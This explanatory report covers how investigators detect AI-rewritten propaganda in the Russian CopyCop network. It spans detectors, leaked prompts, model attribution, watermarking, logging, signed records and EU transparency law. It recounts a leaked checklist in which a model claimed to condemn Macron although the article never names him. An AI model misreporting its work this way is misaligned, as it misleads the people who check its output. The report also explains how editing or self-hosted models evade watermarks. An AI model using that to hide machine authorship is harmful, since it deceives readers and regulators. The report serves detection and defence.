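A careful operator can make any one article pass for ordinary journalism, but a campaign has to publish many articles with the same slant, usually produced with the same model, instructions and sources. An investigator who collects a few hundred of them can measure differences too small to see in one article, and look for repeated sentences and the operators' mistakes.

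### Why weak signals add up

Suppose an authorship detector flags 20 percent of the articles that a model has rewritten and 5 percent of those that people wrote alone. A flag on one article is weak evidence that a model rewrote it. But out of 100 articles from one website, the detector should flag about 20 if a model rewrote them all. If people wrote them all, it should flag about 5, and rarely more than 10.

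The same reasoning can estimate how much of a site came from a model without deciding which articles did. If s is the share of rewritten articles, the detector should flag a share of

0.20 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s).

If it flags 14 percent of the site's articles, s is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05), or 60 percent. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used a more elaborate method of this kind on peer reviews for four AI conferences. It estimated that models could have written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text.

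Averaging over many articles cancels out a detector's random errors but not its consistent ones. A detector that mistakes one formulaic football report for machine text will probably make the same mistake with hundreds of similar reports. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) therefore treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement instead of a label, and uses texts of known origin to estimate how often each detector is wrong.

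Signals from single articles are also getting stronger. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked general-purpose models whether a person or a machine had written each document. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised machine prose in 81 percent of those in which a model had written or revised a person's ideas, and never mistook fully human prose for a machine's. Reframed news belongs in that category, and most of the older detectors did far worse on edited news. However, documents in the full collection averaged 751 words, so the result is weak evidence about single sentences.

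### Instructions left in the text

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a real campaign's articles. It compares PROPAGIA, a collection of 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in the Russian CopyCop network, with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 mainstream sources belonging to the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025. Many of the campaign's sites were already going offline, so PROPAGIA contains whatever was still reachable and is not a random sample.

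The team had a language model, Qwen3.6, search every campaign article for leaks, meaning traces of the generation process that the operators had published by accident. It found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites, and gave each affected article one label:

- In 115 articles, the model commented on its task, for example by noting that the original article did not mention President Macron.
- In 81 articles, most of them on one website, the model posed as an expert, often one with "over 30 years of experience".
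- In 42 articles, there was stray English in the French text.

Together these make up about 9 percent of the collection. The counts are approximate because nobody checked Qwen's labels against human ones, and stray English is weak evidence. One example is an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, which could easily come from a site's blogging software.

The comments are much stronger evidence because they can show what the operators wanted. One article opened with the model's checklist of how it had complied with ten instructions. The operators had told it to rework an existing article in French, remove mentions of other media, condemn the French and Ukrainian leadership, and present Vladimir Putin favourably. Because they specified the slant themselves, identifying it doesn't require assuming a neutral baseline, as a slant detector must.

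The checklist is a less reliable record of what the model did. It lists a direct condemnation of Macron, with the words "We firmly oppose" as evidence. In the article, those words refer to conspiracy theories, and Macron's name does not appear.

Searching for leaks catches only careless operators. The search found no leaks on 34 of the sites, and Icard and colleagues warn that an article without leaks may still come from a model. A leak also doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest reporter might forget to delete a chatbot's closing remark. An investigator has to read the request in the leaked text and check whether it also appears on other sites.

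### What the campaign's articles have in common

If the operators applied the checklist widely, its effects should be visible across the whole collection. Icard and colleagues compared the two sets of articles using measures they had defined independently of it. One was a program called VAGO, which counts words from fixed lists and calculates

objectivity = O / (O + S).

O is the number of factual markers, such as names, dates and amounts, plus some vague words that VAGO does not treat as opinion. S is the number of subjective markers, including evaluative words and first-person words such as "we" and "our". A text with an O of three and an S of one scores 0.75.

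The team measured sourcing as the share of sentences that contained a quotation. They also split each article into ten parts to track how positive or negative it was from beginning to end. After removing duplicates, they counted the articles that shared more than half of their sentences with another article. The table pairs these measures with the instructions they were meant to test.

| Instruction in the checklist | Measure | Mainstream press | PROPAGIA |
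|---|---|---|---|
| Rework an existing article | Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | 10% |
| Remove mentions of other media | Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn certain leaders | Subjectivity | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Condemn certain leaders | Objectivity | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Stress France's economic problems | Negative sentiment | Lower and stable | Higher and rising |

PROPAGIA was also vaguer than the mainstream press overall, and less objective on 19 of the 20 topics the team identified. The exception was the Jeffrey Epstein scandal, the subject of the article with the checklist. The campaign's articles scored as more negative on three sentiment models and a count of emotional words. One article about thefts of expensive bicycles accused Macron's government of ignoring the problem and so worsening "an already critical economic situation".

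The differences all fit the checklist, though some fit only loosely. Removing the names of other media does not require removing quotations from politicians or witnesses. An instruction to make an article different from its source would not obviously lead to repeated sentences, although reusing the same material on many sites would. Repetition is also stronger evidence of copying than of AI, since a campaign can copy text without a model. Icard and colleagues did not compare how the articles treat Putin, Macron and Zelensky, which would be a more specific test because ordinary bad journalism would be unlikely to produce that exact pattern.

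A larger problem with the comparison is that the two collections differ in authorship (machine or human), aim (propaganda or news), and outlet. Any of these differences could explain why one collection has fewer quotations. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the match with the leaked instructions makes the campaign's method a more likely explanation.

That argument helps, but earlier evidence suggests poor sourcing is common in propaganda generally. Faye and colleagues sampled an older set of pro-Russian articles and found adequate sources in 35 percent, compared with 80 percent for mainstream articles. To separate the causes, researchers would also need propaganda written by people and honest news rewritten by a model, ideally about the same events.

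These measures, like detectors of biased wording, could miss skilful reframing. VAGO would give the political and neutral versions of the bus fare sentence about the same score. PROPAGIA was easy to distinguish partly because its operators asked for open condemnation.

### Which model did the writing

Knowing which model a campaign uses can help investigators link its websites or identify which company might hold records. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, attributed the CopyCop articles to Llama 3. Some of the team's evidence came from outside the text, including a login page for software used with private language models, which was on a domain linked to John Mark Dougan.

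Icard and colleagues tested the attribution with a method that Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAIDAR*. When a language model rewrites a text, it tends to change machine-written text less than human-written text, presumably because the machine's text already resembles what it would write itself. RAIDAR measures the change as

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text),

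where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

Suppose a person writes "Fares up again" and a model changes it to "Fares are up again". The model has added four characters, including a space, and the longer version has 18, so the similarity is 1 − 4/18, or 0.78. Given the machine-written headline "Fares rose again", the model might add only a full stop, which would make the similarity 1 − 1/17, or 0.94.

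RAIDAR is not accurate enough to judge a single news article. Mao and colleagues report an F1 of about 60 out of 100 on news paragraphs, compared with 55 for the best rival method. But in a test set where half the texts came from a model, a program that flagged everything would score 67. Averaging scores over thousands of articles can still show a difference that is hard to see in individual scores.

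Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles in both collections, using seven different requests. Three were the Llama 3 versions that Insikt Group suspected: Llama 3.1, Dolphin and Lexi. The other four, Mistral, Zephyr, Gemma and Qwen2, were for comparison. As predicted, all three suspected models changed the campaign's articles less than the mainstream ones. So did Mistral and Zephyr, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed the campaign's articles more, and Qwen2 showed no significant difference.

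Five of the seven models therefore fitted the prediction, but their results are not independent. Dolphin and Lexi are modified versions of Llama 3, and Zephyr is based on Mistral, so the five models come from only two families, Llama and Mistral. Icard and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Llama attribution and suggests that the campaign may have used Mistral models too. The first conclusion is fair if "supports" means only "is consistent with". If the results for Gemma and Qwen2 count against those models, the result for Mistral should count in its favour at least as much as Llama's does.

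The method was not designed to identify a particular model. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) suggests that the amount of rewriting can reveal which model probably wrote a text. But Mao and colleagues presented RAIDAR's ability to use one model to detect another's writing as an advantage. In their tests, rewriting with GPT-3.5 detected text from Ada, an older and smaller model, better than text from GPT-3.5 itself. Llama could therefore leave an article mostly unchanged even if another model had written it.

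The comparison also has the same confounds as the measures of style, since a model might edit the two sets differently because of their sources or subject matter. The overall effect was small, as whether an article came from PROPAGIA or the mainstream press explained only about 2 percent of the variation in average similarity between articles. The test took an average of 95.5 hours per model on a high-end graphics chip, which limits how many models a team can try.

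Newer methods address attribution more directly. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted one language model separately to the writing of each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Their system, ATLAS, attributes a text to the family whose adapted model best predicts its words, and limits the influence of any single token. It was right 99.7 percent of the time on familiar kinds of text from model versions it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 84.3 percent on text from new versions, and to 74.3 percent when the kinds of text were also new. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

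ATLAS would be a natural follow-up to the RAIDAR result because it covers both Llama and Mistral and was tested on texts about as short as PROPAGIA's articles. But it assigns every text to one of its five model families, even when the true source is outside them. Its test texts were also written from scratch, whereas a campaign's rewrite keeps some of the original reporter's words.

General-purpose models can name the developer of the model that wrote a text without a list of candidates. In a test on stories, news and opinion pieces from 34 models, Desai and colleagues found that the best three named the right company for about 98 percent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, the best result was 35 percent. Those three models attributed at least 89 percent of the texts from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to Anthropic's Claude. The researchers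 suspect the reason is that Kimi's developer trained it on Claude's output.

This error is consistent, so testing more articles can't correct it. An investigator who tested 1,000 articles by Kimi K3 would get the wrong answer for about 900 of them and might feel sure of the result. The risk is greatest when covert campaigns run open-weight models on their own servers, because these models are often the hardest to identify.

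### Following stories from site to site

Icard and colleagues started with a list of websites that other investigators had already exposed. To find an unknown network, someone has to monitor a large part of the news and look for sites that behave alike. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, did this for 29 million articles from 4,076 websites, published between January 2022 and July 2023. Their system works in four steps:

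1. Split each article into passages of at most 100 words and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Group passages with similar meanings into stories, such as a particular court ruling or company takeover.
3. Label each passage as for, against or neutral towards the main people, organisations and things in its story.
4. Use the order in which websites published each story to infer which sites tend to copy from which.

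The system found 146,212 stories. The table shows how well its parts did when the team checked them.

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping passages into stories | Passages that belonged in their story | 99.3% |
| Telling whether two articles cover the same story | F1 | 0.793 |
| Judging the stance of news text | Macro-F1 | 0.849 |
| Placing websites on the US left-right scale | Correlation with an outside rating | 0.51 |

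The first result, from only 30 stories, shows that the groups contained few wrong passages, but it doesn't show that they contained all the right ones. The second is a better guide to overall accuracy, though slightly inflated because the team chose the system's similarity threshold on the same test data. A correlation of 0.51 is moderate, so the political scores are more useful for comparing groups of sites than for judging a single site.

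Hanley and colleagues looked for clusters of sites that shared stories and found one containing 338 websites with the names of local newspapers. They used registration records to trace the sites to a single owner, Metric Media. The sites shared much of their text, and the system rated 88 percent of them as right-leaning, even though they seldom wrote about Republicans or Democrats. The approach can therefore identify a network from its publishing behaviour, even one whose lean would be hard to spot in a single article.

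A cluster can suggest where to look for a coordinated campaign, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The same analysis grouped 885 mainstream and tabloid sites together, along with 492 local ones, and nobody would call those coordinated campaigns. Sites may publish the same stories because they buy them from the same news agency. The copying estimates also assume that each site took a given story from exactly one other site in the collection, which often won't be true.

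Evidence from outside the text can show more directly that the same people control several sites. Insikt Group found that CopyCop's operators had registered 35 American-themed sites on the same day in January 2025 and almost certainly hosted them on one server. As of September 2025, 29 of those sites had still published only rewritten news and none of the network's original fabrications. Finding a network at that stage would give journalists time to warn readers before it spread an invented scandal.

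Hanley and colleagues' system might miss such sites because it processes only English text and relies on existing lists of outlets, while propaganda sites often appear and vanish quickly. It also tracks stance rather than framing. The neutral and political versions of the fare story might both count as neutral towards the council, so a network that changed only the emphasis could go undetected.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

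Slant in a campaign's rewritten article is much easier to see once an investigator finds the original. Both articles describe the same event, so differences between them can't come from the choice of subject.

Story tracking can narrow the search to earlier articles about the same event. Matching quotations, figures and pictures can then identify the likely source, as Wack and colleagues found with DC Weekly. Suppose a newspaper reports that a council voted 6 to 5 to raise the single bus fare and froze the price of a weekly pass. A campaign site then publishes a version that adds the date of the elections and leaves out the weekly pass. Comparing the two articles sentence by sentence reveals both changes.

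One such omission could be innocent, since a shorter article has to leave something out. Whether many omissions favour the same side is more informative. Suppose each of ten rewrites drops one important fact, and an honest editor would be equally likely to drop a fact that favours the council or one that counts against it. The chance that all ten of an honest editor's omissions would favour the same side is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent. A real analysis would need people to judge which side each fact favours, preferably without knowing which version came from the campaign.

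Icard and colleagues compared PROPAGIA with mainstream articles on similar subjects but did not match its articles to their sources. Matching them would let researchers test unexamined parts of the checklist, such as the instruction not to write about people the original did not mention. It would also remove much of the confounding in the comparison, because each article's source would serve as its baseline.

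The main practical difficulty is finding the right source. A rewrite may combine several articles or translate one from another language, and many outlets may have published nearly the same agency report. If the investigator picks the wrong one, ordinary differences between two reporters will look like deliberate changes.

Even when investigators have the right source, a change in meaning does not prove that anyone asked for it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Investigators can allow for this by having the suspected model, or several likely ones, rewrite the same source with a neutral prompt. If those versions leave out the weekly pass as often as the campaign's articles do, the model probably omits it without being told to, and the omission is weak evidence of the operators'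 intentions.

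## Marking text at its source

The detection methods covered so far try to infer where a text came from after it is finished. A model's developer or a publisher can also mark a text when they produce it, recording its origin so that others can check it later.

A mark can support the claim that a particular model wrote the text, that a particular publisher issued it, or that somebody has altered it since. None of these claims shows whether the text is fair. A model can write a balanced report of the bus fare vote, a reputable newspaper can sign a slanted one, and an editor may alter an article to correct a mistake. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), visible labels are likewise meant to tell readers about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

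| Mark | What a match supports | After copying and pasting | After a few words change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the word choices | One developer's model probably chose many of the words | Survives | Weaker, but can survive in a long text |
| Developer's log | One developer's system returned this text | Still matches | Only a search by similarity can match |
| Signed record | The signer issued exactly this text or file | Usually lost | The signature no longer fits |

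### Watermarks made of favoured words

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a matching test can find. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that many later papers build on. It adds the pattern while the model is writing:

1. Before the model picks a token, a program uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. The split looks random, but anyone who knows the rule can reproduce it.
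2. The program slightly raises the probability of every token on the favoured list.
3. The model picks a token in the usual way, and the program makes a new split for the next one.

Readers notice nothing, because the list changes at every step. Somebody who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens in a text were favoured. If each list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, human writers will hit it about that often by accident, while the watermarked model will hit it more often. The test is

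z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens and g is the number of favoured ones. The top line is the surplus over the number expected by chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number.

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and the test flags a text when z reaches 4. The bus fare sentence has about 25 tokens, so an average of 12.5 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5. To be flagged, the sentence needs 23 favoured tokens, or 92 percent, because 22 would give a z of only 3.8. A 200-token passage needs 129, or 64.5 percent. A text of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach the threshold even if every token is favoured.

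The strict threshold keeps false alarms rare. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives the chance of a false positive as 3 in 100,000. The table shows how the threshold affects the detection rate if, hypothetically, the watermark makes the model choose favoured tokens 75 percent of the time.

| Text (illustration) | Favoured tokens needed | Favoured tokens expected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
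| 25 tokens, all from the model | 23 | 18.75 | 3% |
| 25 tokens, 8 from the model | 23 | 14.5 | Under 0.1% |
| 200 tokens, all from the model | 129 | 150 | Over 99.9% |
| 400 tokens, 120 from the model | 240 | 230 | 16% |

A watermark is therefore nearly useless for detecting that a model changed six words of a sentence, though it is excellent evidence when the model wrote the whole passage.

Pooling many such sentences makes the mark easier to detect. The mixed sentence in the second row has an average z of 0.8. If an investigator pooled 100 of them from one website, about 1,450 of the 2,500 tokens would be favoured, against 1,250 expected by chance, and z would be 8. This works only if the same developer's model changed all the sentences and marked its output each time.

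The z-score formula is an approximation. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the count of favoured tokens follows a binomial distribution, which resembles the formula's bell curve only when the sample is large enough. The approximation does little harm here, since the exact chance of 23 or more favoured tokens out of 25 is about 1 in 100,000. False positives on real text are a bigger concern. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more of them in practice than the z-test predicts. A likely reason is that writers repeat names and stock phrases, so the tokens are not independent. A newsroom would be wise to run the test on its own human-written archive before trusting the stated error rate.

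Predictable wording also weakens the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which a person and a model would finish the same way. News is full of phrases that a writer can't vary, such as "from $2.00 to $2.20". A rewrite that keeps the names, numbers and quotations of its source leaves the model fewer choices of wording, so accurate reframing will tend to carry a weaker watermark than invented text.

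### SynthID-Text

Favouring some words changes the model's odds slightly. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which describes a version of the same method, gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine it, and anyone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices are consistent with it.

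SynthID-Text does this by holding a small tournament for each token. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1, the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Suppose "overcast" has probability p and "grey" is the only alternative. If both draws are "overcast", it must win. If the draws differ, it wins half the time on average over all possible keys. Its overall chance is

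p² + 2p(1 − p) × ½ = p,

exactly what it was without the watermark. But the winning words now have higher scores than chance would give them, and this is what the detector measures. When the two words are equally likely, the winner's average score is 0.625 instead of 0.5. When one has a probability of 99 percent, both draws are nearly always the same word, and the average is only 0.505. The full method runs many rounds for each token, which strengthens the pattern.

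Google's evidence suggests that watermarking need not make writing worse, although some critics argue that any influence on word choice must do so. According to Anthropic's account, Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, said quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with the main developers, the drafters set the cut-off for short texts at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

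### Which models carry a watermark

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Other large developers followed when European law began to require marking. Anthropic has committed to marking text from Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026. The commitment applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. According to the United Nations University, the marking covers the programming interface (API) as well as the chat product and coding tools.

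OpenAI took a narrower approach in October 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company's system, textGrain, marks eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for users in the European Union, and that API customers anywhere can turn it on. A covert campaign that rewrites news automatically would probably use the API and would have no reason to turn on the marking.

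OpenAI's figures for its text watermark test are modest. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the test catches about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. If a campaign used ChatGPT to write 100 of 10,000 passages and people wrote the rest, the test would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 99. If an editor changed a quarter of the words in the campaign's passages, the test would catch only about 17 of them.

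Watermarks survive editing better in longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which somebody has changed 200 tokens. Because each list depends on the previous token, those changes can remove the evidence from up to 400 tokens. If every token was originally favoured, the other 600 would still give a z of 6.3, well above the threshold. Real watermarks start out weaker, but the example shows why detection works much better on a full-length article than on a paragraph.

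Each developer's test recognises only that developer's watermark, so an investigator who doesn't know which model a campaign used may have to try them all. Ten independent tests with a false positive rate of 1 percent each would flag almost 10 percent of human texts at least once. The European code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use. That would reduce needless tests.

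Access to detectors is also limited. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company gives researchers access to its detector first. The code permits such restrictions because a weak result could mislead the public, but it requires free access for journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service.

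A positive result is also weak evidence of how much the model contributed. Anthropic warns that its watermark can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate a human draft could leave an AI watermark in it. The concern is stronger for translation, because Claude chooses every word. In a proofread text, nearly all the words are still the author's, and Claude's corrections may be too few to detect.

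### Searching a developer's logs

A developer can also keep copies of what its model writes. The European code defines logging as recording content word for word and indexing it for later lookup. An investigator would submit a suspicious article, and the developer would search its records for a match. Logging requires no hidden mark in the text, so it still works after the text is copied from site to site.

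An exact search is fast and almost never wrong about a long text, but it fails if even one word has changed. Retrieval by similarity tolerates rewording better because it compares texts by meaning, as Hanley and colleagues' system did for news stories, and returns the closest matches to the suspicious text. It is a poor test for a single news sentence, since a reporter who had never used a chatbot could describe the fare rise in almost the same words as a sentence in the log. A full article is more distinctive because two writers seldom choose the same facts and quotations and put them in the same order.

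Logs could even reveal reframing by deletion, such as cutting the sentence about the frozen weekly pass. Deletion adds no words to carry a watermark, but the log contains the whole shortened article, so a search would find it.

The log would not show what the operator had asked for. The code confines logging to a system's output and creates no general duty to keep users' instructions, so the log could lack both the original article and the request to shorten it. This limit is reasonable, since a log of everything that journalists paste into a chatbot would endanger their sources. The code also makes logging optional, treats it as insufficient on its own, and gives users, presumably including propagandists, control over what a signatory stores and for how long.

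### Signed records

A provenance record is signed or logged information about where a text came from and how it was changed. The main open standard for signed records is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs already use. A signed record is produced and checked in three steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes completely if a single character does.
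2. It puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the publisher's name and the time, and signs the record with a private key.
3. A reader's software recalculates the hash and uses the publisher's public certificate to check the signature.

If the content still matches the record, the reader knows who signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. The method doesn't use statistics, so it works as well for one sentence as for a book.

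Text is harder to sign than a photograph because it is so easily copied out of its file. The European code distinguishes "containerised text", such as the text in a PDF, Word document or web page file, from "free-form text", such as the words a reader sees in a chat or on a website. Only containerised text can hold a signed record, so a person who copies a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email leaves the record behind. Anthropic attaches C2PA credentials to supported file types, including common image formats, and relies on the watermark for plain text.

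Readers therefore can't conclude anything from a missing record, and even a valid one proves only what the signer put in it. Claude's credential records that Claude made or processed the file but doesn't identify the user. A campaign could get a certificate for a front company and sign every article it published. Readers would know that the articles came from that company, but not who was paying for them.

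### Would signed originals expose altered copies?

If a newspaper signs its report of the bus fare vote and a campaign site publishes a reframed version, the signature will not alert readers to the change, because the campaign has no reason to copy it. When DC Weekly still copied articles word for word, it replaced the original outlet's name with its own. Readers also can't treat an unsigned article as suspicious as long as many honest outlets don't sign their text.

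A signed, dated copy of an article gives investigators a reliable original to compare with a rewrite. It shows exactly what the newspaper published and when, even if the newspaper has since edited or deleted the page. It would also help when a campaign names its source. CopyCop's *Miami Chronicle* attributed a headline about NATO's weapons to *The National Interest*, and a fact-checker with the magazine's signed article could have shown what the magazine had really published. Checking the magazine's website might do nearly as well, so the signature matters most when the page has changed or when someone has faked the website too.

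A publisher could also sign a hash of each sentence. A browser tool could then show that 18 of a copy's sentences match the signed original, two have changed, and the one about the weekly pass is missing. This would expose selective cuts in a near-verbatim copy, but it would fail on CopyCop's usual articles, where no sentence matches because a model has translated or rewritten the whole text.

The same tool would flag honest changes. Newspapers correct and update stories all day, so a site that republished the morning version under licence would appear to have tampered with the evening one. To avoid this, publishers would need to sign every version and keep the old ones available.

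A publisher's signature also cannot confirm who wrote a text. If the *Port St. Joe Star* had signed the column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", the signature would have been valid, because the newspaper did publish it.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI output. Deployers must tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated a text on a matter of public interest. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

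The voluntary Code of Practice of June 2026 sets out practical steps for complying with the Act. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The published list also includes several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show how they comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued in July, interpret the Act with examples but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

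Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. Deployers got no extra time to add labels. Text that a model wrote before 2 August also needs a label if a deployer published it after that date, unless an exception applies.

### The rules applied to a sentence and an article

The table shows how the rules seem to apply when a chatbot turns the neutral fare sentence into the political version and when it rewrites the whole report around the coming elections.

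| Rule | One reframed sentence (25 tokens) | Rewritten article (400 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark (AI Act) | Probably required | Required |
| Watermark (code) | Not required | Required |
| Signed metadata (code) | Only in a file that can hold it | Only in a file that can hold it |
| Visible label for readers (AI Act) | Required unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Same |

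It is unclear whether a reframed news sentence must be marked, because the guidelines and the code draw different lines. The guidelines exclude single words, image captions and similar short pieces of text from the marking duty, but a full news sentence is not among their examples. They also exempt grammar correction, minor polishing and translation. Rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning does need a mark, and changing the frame fits that description closely. However, the code requires no watermark below 200 tokens, since current methods are too unreliable on such short text, and plain text can't hold signed metadata. A chatbot's provider could therefore comply with the code and still return the reframed sentence unmarked. The code says the threshold is expected to fall as methods improve.

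An operator might instead ask for the complete article with only that sentence changed. The output is then longer than 200 tokens, so the code calls for a watermark. But the model copies nearly all the words and can place the pattern only in the few it chooses, which would probably be too few for the test to detect.

The guidelines exempt translations from marking, but Anthropic marks them anyway. The guidelines also give a translated article as an example of a text that needs no visible label because a person has reviewed it, which suggests that an unreviewed translation may need one.

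The duty to label has no 200-token limit and clearly covers the fare story. One example in the guidelines is an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision. If the model wrote only one sentence, the code allows the publisher to label just that sentence.

Most reputable newspapers will seldom need the label, because the Act exempts text that has had human review or editorial control, provided that a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance of the article and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The publisher must also make the contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find. If a model makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the article, such as reframing the opening sentence, the exemption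 lapses and the article must be labelled.

For reframed news, this exemption is the largest gap in the rules. All four versions of the fare sentence would pass a fact-check, and the conditions don't require the reviewer to check whether an article leans to one side. A front company with a named editor who checked the facts could therefore publish slanted rewrites without a label. The exemption is still defensible, since a law that made officials judge the balance of news articles would be far more dangerous than a missing label. The loss may also be small, because the label in Khatiwada and colleagues' experiment did little to help readers tell a slanted rewrite from a fair one.

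### Operators who ignore the rules

A covert operator will not cooperate with any of these measures. CopyCop already runs modified Llama models on its own servers, where no developer can add a watermark, keep a log or attach a credential.

The law does not exempt such operators. According to the guidelines, AI systems released under open-source licences must still comply with Article 50. A model offered for download on its own is not a complete system, so its developer has no duty to mark, though the guidelines encourage it. Anyone who builds a system from the model and uses it becomes responsible. CopyCop's operators, who publish in French for readers in France, would therefore have to both mark and label their articles. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A regulator would probably be unable to collect it from an anonymous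 group in Russia.

Marking may make deception harder for small contractors, even if it can't prevent it. A campaign that wants unmarked text has to use a service that doesn't mark or run its own model, which takes equipment and technical skill. This would do little to hinder a state-backed network, since CopyCop switched to running its own models before the European rules applied. Some campaigns still use commercial chatbots. The Iranian operators behind the invented columnists relied on ChatGPT into 2026, and a watermark might have given a suspicious editor something to test. But they at least sometimes supplied their own drafts, which would have weakened the watermark, and OpenAI's default marking would have covered them only if they appeared to be users in the EU.

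Signatures help honest publishers prove where their work came from, because a newspaper controls its signature and can apply it to everything it issues. Watermarks may instead put honest publishers at a disadvantage. A newspaper that translates its reports with Claude will publish watermarked text, while a propagandist with a private model will publish text in which no test finds a watermark. If editors or platforms treat that result as a sign of human work, the propagandist will seem more credible and the newspaper less. Anthropic states that its test can't confirm that a person wrote a text, and any tool that reports the result should make that equally clear.

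Signed and dated originals are probably the better choice for a newsroom worried about reframed copies of its reporting. They are useful whichever model the operators run, because the comparison depends on what the newspaper published, not on any mark in the copy.
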